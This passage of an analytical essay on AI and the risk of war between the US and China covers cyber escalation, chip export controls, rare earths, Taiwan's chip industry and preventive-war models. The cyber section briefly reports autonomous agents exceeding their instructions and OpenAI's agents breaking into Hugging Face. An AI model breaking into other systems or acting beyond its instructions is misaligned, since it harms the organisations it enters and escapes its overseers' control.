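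States have also shown considerable restraint in response to cyberattacks. In 2023 and 2024, American agencies disclosed that Chinese government hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of power, water and transport companies. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a future conflict. The United States did not respond with force, although it was confident who was responsible and thought their purpose was hostile. An accidental intrusion in peacetime is therefore unlikely to start a war.

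That record is less reassuring about a crisis, when leaders may already expect an attack and have little time to investigate. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, cited by AsiaOne, warns that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or be taken over by someone else, and that its victim might struggle to tell whether the harm was accidental or ordered. If such a system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

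Automated defences could shorten the time further. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes a case in which one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what has happened. Brundage calls the extreme version a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped drive down American share prices sharply within minutes. He thinks competition makes this more likely because a military that insists on slow human decisions will fear losing to one that doesn't.

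Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an intruder had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win. Rendall and colleagues are describing deliberate attacks, but a forgotten AI agent could do similar damage.

Talking to the other side would help only if it answered promptly and knew the truth. Chinese officials refused to take American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says Beijing may need days to agree on a response in such a situation. An American president might answer sooner and still be wrong. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry and Xi had called on the first day, the president could have denied American involvement in good faith,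 and Chinese investigators might later have found evidence that he was wrong.

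## Chip controls, rare earths and economic pressure

Governments usually justify export controls on grounds of national security. The United States has used them since 2022 to keep the best AI chips from China. In 2025 China responded to American pressure with controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. Some car factories in the United States and Europe had to stop work as a result.

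### How a bottleneck becomes a weapon

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that global trade comes to run mostly through a few hubs, because companies tend to choose the supplier or network that everyone else already uses. This can happen without anyone planning it, and a government with authority over a hub can then use it against other countries. Many scholars had expected trade to spread power more widely. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two leading theorists of economic interdependence, thought that trade networks would develop many centres and that dependence would usually be mutual.

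A government can exploit a hub in an economic network by watching what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or by cutting a rival off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require legal or physical control of the hub and domestic institutions that let the government use that control. One of their examples is SWIFT, a service based near Brussels through which some 11,000 financial institutions send payment instructions. Acting together, the United States and its European allies could read SWIFT's records and shut countries out. The US government could also use the internet for surveillance by demanding data from American internet companies, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off from the internet.

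American control over AI chips meets both conditions. Nvidia is an American company, and the Commerce Department also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which include nearly all advanced chips. Edward Fishman, writing in Foreign Affairs, argues that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, and he puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85 percent.

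China has a near monopoly on refining rare earths. In 2024 it accounted for 91 percent of the world's refining and 61 percent of its mining, according to figures cited in S&P Global's *US says China agreed to address rare earth supply concerns* (2026). Other countries have ore, but building refineries would take them years, and China restricts exports of the equipment.

Using a chokepoint gives the target a reason to find a way around it. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless. Farrell and Newman think hubs can resist such efforts in the short to medium term. China and the United States are now each trying to escape the other's chokepoint, and neither knows which will succeed first.

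### From the first chip controls to the truce

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration barred the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips, and of the software and machines for making them. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called the policy a landmark in relations between the two countries. The limits in the first version depended heavily on how fast chips could exchange data with each other, so Nvidia could sell China versions that were slower in that respect but otherwise nearly as powerful. The administration closed this large gap in October 2023. A commentator at CNAS (2023) wrote at the time that export controls would "remain a moving target".

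In December 2024 the Biden administration blacklisted another 140 companies, most of them Chinese, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes. China responded the next day by banning sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. It also banned all exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to the American armed forces.

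On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world, China responded by requiring licences to export several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Shipments fell sharply. *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* (Freymann, 2025) reports that some factories making defence components discussed cutting shifts.

China's restrictions on rare earths seem to have helped it loosen a US control on AI chips, although it first imposed them because of tariffs. That same month, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. In July it reversed the decision, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

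The most serious round began at the end of September 2025, when the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and on related equipment and technology. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad with even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does over foreign chips made with American technology. China said it would review sales of rare earths for use in the most advanced chips case by case. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

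Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea on 30 October. Lowenkron (2025) reports the White House's account of the terms in *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms*. China would suspend the October controls for a year, issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, end its investigations of American chip companies and buy more soybeans. The United States would drop the threatened tariff, halve another and suspend the extension of its blacklist. The main American chip controls and China's export licensing system stayed in place.

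In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warned that these sales would help China develop better frontier models.

### The 2026 summits and the remote-access rule

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. After the Beijing summit, the White House announced that China would address American concerns about rare earth shortages. S&P Global noted that the Chinese commerce ministry's summary did not mention rare earths. In September the two governments agreed to extend the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. Both renewed their suspensions in early November, including the American suspension on the blacklist, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list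 measures* (Ma, 2026).

A week later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a new rule on AI chips outside China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power did not count as an export. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore legally rent them in Malaysia, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule is meant to bring the limits on renting chips closer to those on shipping them, according to BIS's own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

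Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by another law firm, gives the details:

- Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers.
- Those customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.
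- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip power. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network.
- The rule also covers chips that are already abroad, if their owner starts using them for such customers. Data centres that were already serving them must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November.
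- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, but sellers must report the transactions.

Twelve million units equals the computing power of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. At the 40 percent efficiency typical of training, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. A Chinese developer could rent smaller amounts in many separate data centres, but it would have to link them to train one large model, and the limit would then apply to their combined power. Running a finished model for customers doesn't require linking data centres, so the rule should hinder the training of Chinese models more than their everyday use.

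Enforcement will be difficult because the licence requirement depends on what the seller knows about the final customer. The Bureau's legal authority is also less clear over rented computing than over shipments, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to settle the question, but the Senate has not.

### Whether the controls have slowed China

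The controls have hurt China's chip industry most clearly by limiting its access to machinery. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* cites a Chinese company that told investors its operations had stalled because it could not get "bottleneck equipment". But in September 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The American controls were meant to hold China at 14 or 16 nanometres, an older and less efficient generation. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes this as part of a pattern of American officials underestimating China's ability to get round technical limits. Chinese developers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this would take more electricity and effort.

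Others obtained the chips they wanted. The Chinese company iFlytek rented Nvidia chips through third parties, and China's leading nuclear weapons laboratory also got around its blacklisting. If the earlier estimates are right, smuggling and foreign rental supply more than half of China's computing power. In that case, the controls on sales could have had a much larger effect if the United States had closed both channels in 2022.

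The United States has seven or nine times as much compute as China, but some of that gap would exist without the controls because American technology companies spend far more on data centres. American models are only six to nine months ahead. The controls have probably reduced China's compute a lot without delaying its models as much. Their effect may grow as developers need more chips to run AI agents for millions of customers, since a Chinese company can copy an American method much more easily than it can copy a chip factory.

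The controls also gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei. If China's subsidised chip factories succeed, the United States will lose its chokepoint, partly because it imposed the controls.

### Trade expectations and the oil embargo of 1941

Liberal theorists argue that trade prevents war because fighting would destroy that trade. Realists answer that a country that depends on imports is vulnerable and may try to seize what it needs. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (Snyder, 2015) finds considerable evidence for both claims. In *Economic Interdependence and War*, Copeland (2014) tries to reconcile them by arguing that a dependent state will keep the peace while its leaders expect trade to continue, but will become more willing to fight if they expect a rival to cut off that trade.

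A simplified version of the theory needs three quantities. Let *B* be what a state gains if trade continues, *C* what it loses if a rival cuts it off, and *p* the chance that trade continues. Remaining at peace is then worth

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

*C* can be larger than *B*, because a country that has built its industry around an import is worse off without it than if it had never bought it. If *B* is 10 and *C* is 30, peace is worth 6 when *p* is 90 percent but −10 when *p* is 50 percent, even if the two countries trade as much as before. Each side may then try to protect itself by reducing its dependence, which makes the other expect less trade in future. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral.

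Japan in 1941 is the obvious test of economic pressure. It bought most of its oil from the United States. In July Japanese troops occupied southern French Indochina, from which they could threaten the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. On 26 July the United States froze Japanese assets, which in effect ended the oil trade. Japan expected its fuel to run out in two years, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. In return for restoring supplies, the United States wanted Japan to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw from China and Indochina. Japan's leaders refused. They planned to seize the Dutch oilfields and expected the United States to resist, so they attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December to protect their advance.

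The order of events fits Copeland's theory well. The embargo also shows how a control can become harsher than a president intended. Roosevelt seems to have wanted only a limited embargo, but Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, made it total (Cohen, *Wondering Out Loud*). Roosevelt let it stand when he found out, apparently because he feared looking like an appeaser (The Globalist, *The Day That Lives in Infamy*). Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and came from an American policy that went back to the years after the First World War. If Lehmann is right, Japan's leaders judged American intentions correctly, whereas Cohen's account implies that they were reacting partly to one official's zeal.

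The case is weaker as proof that the embargo caused the war. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the United States cut off its oil because of its conquests, so Japanese expansion led to both the embargo and the war. Benjamin Fordham, reviewing the book in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, adds that many of the people who might have accepted the American terms had already been removed from Japanese politics, some by assassination. Those who remained valued great-power status so highly that they chose a war many of them expected to lose. Other leaders might have chosen differently under the same embargo.

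Fordham also questions how Copeland chose his evidence. Copeland examined 40 periods between 1790 and 1991 and found support for his theory in 86.7 percent of those he counted. But all of them ended in crisis or war. A fair test would include countries that lost trade, or expected to lose it, and stayed at peace.

### From oil to chips

China has been such a country since 2022. It has lost legal access to the best AI chips and has good reason to expect more restrictions, yet it has not gone to war. Four years is a short time, but Japan attacked within five months of losing its oil.

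A country cut off from chips is less likely to become desperate than one cut off from oil. A data centre can keep running its old chips for years, while a navy stops when its fuel runs out. China can also make its own chips, though worse ones, and has smuggled or rented those it can't make. It has rare earths that the United States badly needs, whereas Japan had little such leverage in 1941. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is the closest equivalent to the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

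In the example above, the most a state can lose in peacetime is 30. If it would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, it has no economic reason to start one deliberately. But it might still risk one by taking a smaller step, such as a blockade, that would secure a supply worth 10 if it succeeded.

| Chance that trade continues | Value of waiting | Highest risk of nuclear war worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 0.4% |
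| 50% | −10 | 2.0% |
| 20% | −22 | 3.2% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a fall in expectations can make leaders accept several times as much nuclear risk without wanting a nuclear war. The result also depends heavily on *C*. If leaders believe AI will decide which country dominates the century, they may put the harm from losing access to chips at 300 instead of 30. A 50 percent chance of a cut-off would then justify a nuclear risk of about 15 percent. Export controls are therefore most dangerous when the targeted government believes that reaching some level of AI first would be decisive, though China's leaders show little sign of believing this.

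In Copeland's theory, the direction of policy matters as much as its severity. Morrison Foerster see a clear long-term trend, with interruptions, towards tighter American controls since 2022. The truce of 2025 lasted a year and its extension only two months, which gives companies little reason to expect stable trade. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But Trump's term ends in January 2029 and chip factories take years to build, so a Chinese planner deciding today whether to rely on American chips has to consider what Trump's successor might do.

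### Controls as a way to buy time

Supporters of the controls think the greater danger is China catching up. They argue that fewer chips for China mean weaker Chinese weapons, and that a longer American lead gives American developers time to make their systems safe before a rival forces them to hurry. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports the second claim, because in it a larger lead always makes the leader safer.

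The argument holds only if American companies spend the extra time on safety. They compete with each other at least as much as with Chinese laboratories, so a control that delays China by a year may not give any of them an extra year for safety work. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a moderate lead can also be more dangerous than a tie, and controls that leave China six to nine months behind might create such a lead. A five-year gap might avoid that danger, but nobody has shown how to achieve one, and a government that expected to fall that far behind would have more reason to resist.

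The military case for chip controls is stronger for some systems than for others. China designed its present nuclear warheads with computers far weaker than today's AI chips, so the controls can do little about them. The controls might do more to slow systems that need a lot of computing power, such as software that searches sensor data for submarines, and the United States would be safer if China got these later. China might likewise say that it would be safer if the United States got such systems later, but the controls do not slow American development.

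### Whether mutual dependence deters

Nye argues that states with entangled economies and information systems are less likely to launch cyberattacks, because they would also hurt themselves. The October 2025 truce between the United States and China suggests that the same concern can restrain economic attacks. Each government had threatened to cut off something the other could not quickly replace, and three weeks later both backed down.

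Fear of retaliation may also have affected how the United States enforced its chip controls. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments said they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

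China has also shown restraint. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that its commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with the November rule. Yet on 24 November, eight days after the rule was issued, the ministry extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). The ban on exports to American military users remained in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

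These episodes are good evidence that mutual dependence can limit a trade war, but much weaker evidence that it can prevent a real war, because neither government was considering one in 2025. Dependence is also a weaker deterrent than a second-strike force. While a country could not rebuild its cities after nuclear retaliation in time to win the war, it can adapt to an embargo by stockpiling, finding other suppliers and building its own plants, as both countries are doing. A government that expects to lose its chokepoint in five years also has some reason to use it sooner, which could make a trade dispute harder to contain.

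Dependence on Chinese minerals could weaken the United States in a long conventional war. American missiles, aircraft and submarines contain rare-earth magnets. If a magnet shortage kept the country from replacing the weapons it used, a president might rely more on nuclear threats. This risk is still speculative, and it would shrink if the United States built up its rare-earth stockpiles and refining capacity.

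Three deadlines in early 2027 will test the present arrangement. The truce expires on 10 January and the suspension of the gallium ban on 27 January. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February to obtain American licences. If the truce lapses and the Commerce Department then refuses the licences, China will have a reason to retaliate and rare-earth controls ready to use.

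## Taiwan's chip factories

The dispute over Taiwan is much older than the island's chip industry. The Chinese Nationalist government fled there in 1949 after losing the civil war, and the People's Republic has claimed the island ever since. In a crisis in 1958, American commanders proposed nuclear strikes on Chinese air bases, but President Eisenhower decided to rely on conventional weapons at first. American law now requires the US government to help Taiwan arm itself, but presidents have mostly left open whether they would fight for it. AI gives both countries an economic stake in the dispute, because American AI companies depend on chips that one firm, TSMC, makes mainly in Taiwan.

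### What the island makes

TSMC produces more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*. Its share of the whole contract chipmaking market is smaller. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026) reports that the company took 69.9 percent of revenue in 2025, almost ten times as much as its nearest rival, Samsung. In *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, van Gerven cites older figures from the research firm TrendForce, which place 68 percent of the world's capacity for advanced chips in Taiwan, and 80 percent of the capacity for those made with extreme ultraviolet light, the most precise method.

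An AI processor also needs advanced packaging, which joins it to stacks of fast memory. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan too. Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips made in Arizona in October 2025, but the chips still had to cross the Pacific for packaging. A factory in Arizona therefore does little to protect American supplies unless there is a packaging plant nearby.

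In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated how much economic output a conflict would destroy in its first year.

| | Blockade of Taiwan | War between the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| World | 5% | 10% |
| United States | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| China | 8.9% | 16.7% |
| Taiwan | 12.2% | 40% |

A war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion. Rhodium Group had earlier estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion at risk, not counting sanctions or any military response. These figures are rough, and they include losses from shipping, finance and ordinary trade as well as from chip shortages. They also predate much of the boom in AI spending. According to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026), Bloomberg warned in February 2026 that a conflict could severely reduce supplies of chips for AI data centres and other products.

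Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost the United States twice as much as a blockade. A president who cared only about the economy would therefore have little reason to fight, unless the blockade seemed likely to last for years or to end with China in control of the factories.

### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" around 2000 for the idea that chips protect Taiwan from attack. On this view, Chinese leaders hold back because a war would cut off chips that their industry needs, and because American leaders, whose industry needs them too, would defend the island. Taiwanese officials still appeal to American self-interest in this way. In September 2026 a senior diplomat argued that arming Taiwan served the American national interest partly because the island supplies the world with semiconductors, according to AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan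 an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

American export controls have reduced what China would lose from a halt in Taiwan's chip production. TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers in November 2024, on American orders. Sherry Hsiao reports in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign chip factories. She infers that China already expects to build its AI industry without Taiwan. She also argues that Beijing wants unification regardless of Taiwan's economic value, so AI has raised the island's importance much more for Washington than for Beijing.

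China still depends on Taiwan more than the law would suggest. If the earlier estimates are right, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad supply more than half of China's computing power, and TSMC made nearly all of them. The H200 chips that Trump has agreed to sell to China are also assembled in Taiwan, according to a New York Times report cited in Shalev's *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS suggests that this may make the purchase harder for Beijing to accept, because it would tie Chinese AI more closely to Taiwan.

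Even if China needed no Taiwanese chips, the prospect of losing a sixth of its output in a war would be a strong deterrent. The threat of losing trade with the rest of the world probably protects Taiwan more than its chips do.

### Whether China could capture the factories

An invader would be unlikely to capture the factories in working order. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable because they need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and its engineers help to maintain them. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the machines remotely.

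Some Americans have proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invades, as Jared McKinney and Peter Harris did in *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal. The threat could help deter China only if its government wanted the factories. If Hsiao is right about Chinese motives, the threat would add little to deterrence and would give the Taiwanese a reason to doubt American intentions.

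The United States might also destroy the factories itself. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said in 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let them fall into Chinese hands. If China had already taken the island, Beijing would see an American strike on the plants as an attack on its own newly recovered territory, and the strike could restart a war that was otherwise ending.

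### Moving production to the United States

The shield gives the United States a reason to defend Taiwan only as long as it depends on Taiwanese chips, and Washington is spending heavily to reduce that dependence. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a trade deal in which Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan's government promised credit guarantees for another $250 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. A Taiwanese official told Focus Taiwan that the deal sets no deadline for the investment.

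In July TSMC pledged another $100 billion, the same amount it had added in March 2025. The pledge brought its planned American investment to $265 billion and its planned factories and packaging plants to 12, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). In September Taiwanese companies were planning to invest a further $20 billion, most of it from the chip and AI server industries, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026).

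Even with these sums, the United States may not be able to do without Taiwan soon. Hsiao quotes Trump as expecting the country to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029, but doubts that the new plants will make a meaningful difference in time, given shortages of labour and water. TrendForce forecast that the American share of advanced capacity would rise only from 12 to 17 percent by 2027, though TSMC has enlarged its plans since then. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says that matching Taiwan's advantages would probably take decades.

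The January deal allows for continued imports. Once a Taiwanese company has finished a plant in the United States, it may import 1.5 times that plant's capacity free of the special tariffs on chips. For every 100 chips it can make in America, it may import another 150, so 60 percent of its American supply could still come from abroad without those tariffs.

Taiwan's government also wants to keep the most advanced chipmaking on the island. Its "N-2" rule requires TSMC's foreign plants to stay at least two generations behind the company's most advanced process. After the July announcement, the cabinet repeated its promise to keep the most advanced work in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin had said that the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely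 to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). He pointed to plans for 16 more factories in Taiwan (*TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US*, 2026). Haver Analytics, an economic data company, argues that the foreign plants strengthen Taiwan's position because research and trial production stay on the island.

If relocating the factories eventually succeeded, it could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. China might be more tempted to attack an island that the United States needed less, but the United States would be less likely to join the war. Suppose, for illustration, that relocation doubled the yearly chance of a Chinese attack from 2 to 4 percent and halved the chance of American intervention from 80 to 40 percent. The yearly chance of a war between the two nuclear powers would stay at 1.6 percent, even though an attack on Taiwan would be twice as likely. Nobody can estimate these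 probabilities well, but American interest in Taiwan predates its chips, so relocation may not change the chance of intervention very much.

### Taiwan at the 2026 summits

The three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 did little to settle how far the United States would go to defend Taiwan. In Beijing in May, Xi warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts", according to the Chinese statement quoted by Fox News (2026). The White House's summary covered trade, fentanyl and Iran but did not mention Taiwan. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said American policy had not changed. But Trump said he was undecided about a large arms sale to Taiwan, as Blanchard and Lee (2026) reported in *Taiwan says it has not been told by US*. He also said the last thing the United States needed was "a war that's 9,500 miles away".

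That $14 billion arms package would be the largest the United States has ever sold to Taiwan. *Arms, chips and communiqués* says Beijing is believed to have threatened to cancel the September summit in Washington if Trump approved it. After the summit, Trump said he and Xi had not spent much time on Taiwan, and the White House's fact sheet again did not mention it (Chew, *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan*, 2026). The package was still on hold at the end of September (ABC News, *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged*, 2026).

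In Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States "does not support" Taiwanese independence, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This is a familiar American formula and falls short of Xi's request in September that the United States oppose independence. Still, a president who postpones arms sales to protect a summit gives Chinese leaders some reason to think he would not fight. Feifei Hung of the Asia Society, writing for DigiChina, sees Taiwan's room for manoeuvre shrinking as China reduces its need for Taiwanese chips and Washington treats the island's security as negotiable.

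The main danger is that China will misjudge American support for Taiwan. Powers-Riggs argues that Trump cannot reduce that support without endangering American AI. If that is right and Chinese leaders rely on Trump's remarks instead, they could start a blockade expecting no resistance and find the American navy opposing them.

### Could the trailing side gain from a halt?

A state losing the AI race might see an advantage in stopping chip production for everyone. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, which is close to Parrack's estimate, and both totals double every year. After three years they have 72 and 8. Now suppose a war closes Taiwan's factories at the start, and China's own factories add half a unit a year while the United States adds nothing. After three years the United States still has 9 units and China has 2.5, so the American lead has shrunk from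 nine times China's compute to less than four times.

China would need 16 years to catch up even under those generous assumptions. In practice, American plants would keep making chips, and a war would also disrupt China's factories, which rely on foreign machines, spare parts and materials. AI progress would also continue on existing chips. Better algorithms have recently mattered more than extra compute, and American companies would still have most of the world's chips to use in developing better algorithms.

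A blockade of Taiwan would make sense as a way to win the AI race only if the United States needed one more generation of chips to build a decisive system and Chinese leaders knew it. If American companies were closer than that, they would probably finish the system with chips they already had, and if they were many years away, China would have time to catch up by less drastic means. There is little evidence that Chinese leaders believe a decisive system is possible. A halt in chip production is more likely to be a side effect of a war over sovereignty, though the prospect of setting back American AI might make such a war look slightly less bad to them.

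### From a blockade to nuclear weapons

China could begin a blockade of Taiwan without firing a shot, by having its coast guard inspect ships bound for the island. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. In *Lights Out?* (2025), Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran 26 war games of a blockade for CSIS and found that natural gas was the weakest point, with stocks lasting about ten days. Gas provides a large share of Taiwan's electricity, so the government would soon have to choose between homes, hospitals and chip factories, and chip production could stop even if no factory were damaged.

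The United States would then have to decide whether to escort supply ships through the blockade. AI could matter most at this point, because a president whose country's largest companies depend on new chips would face strong pressure to restore shipments. But existing data centres would keep running, so the president would have some time to negotiate, at least until Taiwan's electricity failed.

An escort mission could easily lead to fighting, and *Lights Out?* found escalation hard to contain once it began. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), an earlier study by the same three researchers, played out a Chinese invasion 24 times. The United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most versions, but the Americans and Japanese lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and thousands of people. The researchers left nuclear weapons out of that game.

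*Confronting Armageddon* (2024) added nuclear weapons to an earlier war game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and ran it 15 times. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was failing and the players representing China feared that defeat would threaten Communist Party rule. Some games ended in a full nuclear exchange. Offering China a way to stop without humiliation did more to prevent nuclear use than American nuclear threats. In a separate game by the Center for a New American Security, *Dangerous Straits* (2022), the Chinese team exploded a nuclear weapon off Hawaii as a warning.

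A nuclear war could also start by mistake. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. American forces would have good reason to attack DF-26 launchers that threatened their ships and bases, but Chinese commanders might mistake such an attack for the start of a disarming first strike.

War games can reveal paths to disaster that planners had overlooked, but they can't show how likely those paths are. The players know that nobody will die, and the results depend on the designers' assumptions. These games also focused on military forces, so they give little direct evidence about AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to turn into war. This is plausible for the United States, which has much more to lose from a halt in chip production than it did ten years ago. For China, the games suggest that the most dangerous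 motive would be fear for the regime's survival, which would be just as strong if Taiwan made no chips.

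## Fear of decline and preventive war

Fear of future weakness can lead a government to start a preventive war even if its rival has done nothing hostile. A preventive war differs from a pre-emptive one, in which a state strikes because it thinks an enemy is about to attack. In early 1914 German generals expected that by about 1917 Russia, whose army and railways were growing fast, would be too strong to defeat. Some German leaders wanted to fight while they could still win, and they let Russia mobilise first so that Russia would look like the aggressor. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the First World War.

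AI could make either China or the United States fear decline. Chinese leaders might expect American AI to leave their country helpless, or an American president whose country had built AGI might see China about to catch up.

### The commitment problem

Because war is destructive, two governments can nearly always find a settlement that would leave both better off than fighting. James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they sometimes fail to reach one. Governments have reasons to bluff about their strength, so each may misjudge what the other will accept. But bargaining can also fail when neither side has secrets, if one is growing stronger and can't credibly promise to be generous later. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, treat a 2006 article by Robert Powell as the canonical account of this problem.

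A small model shows when an attack would make sense. Two states divide something worth one unit in every period, such as influence over a region. If they fight, the winner takes all of it for good. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ now and p₂ from the next period on. The weight that leaders give to the next period is δ, so everything in dispute is worth 1/(1 − δ) to them today. War costs the declining state *C*. If it attacks now, it can expect

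(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − *C*.

If it waits, the most its rival can offer in the current period is the whole unit. After that, the rival need only offer what the declining state could get by fighting then, or nothing if fighting would no longer be worthwhile. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ·max(0, (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − *C*).

Suppose δ is 0.9, which makes everything in dispute worth 10, and the rising state's chance of victory is about to jump from 40 to 80 percent. If war costs 3, attacking now is worth 6 − 3 = 3 to the declining state. Waiting is worth only 1, because a later war would be worth 2 − 3 = −1, so the rival could then offer it nothing without provoking a war. The declining state therefore attacks, and would do so at any cost below 5, half the value of everything in dispute.

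A peaceful deal would be better for both states than war. If the rising state gave up the whole unit now and 22 percent of every later one, the declining state would receive 3. The rising state would keep shares worth 7, while a war would bring it 4 at most. The deal fails because the rising state would have no reason to keep giving up 22 percent once it was strong, and both governments can see this in advance.

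The result depends on how much power shifts from one period to the next. The table holds δ at 0.9 and the rising state's current chance of victory at 40 percent.

| Rising state's chance of victory next period | Cost below which attacking now pays |
|---|---|
| 40% (no shift) | Never pays |
| 44% | Never pays |
| 46% | 1.4 |
| 48% | 3.2 |
| 50% or more | 5 |

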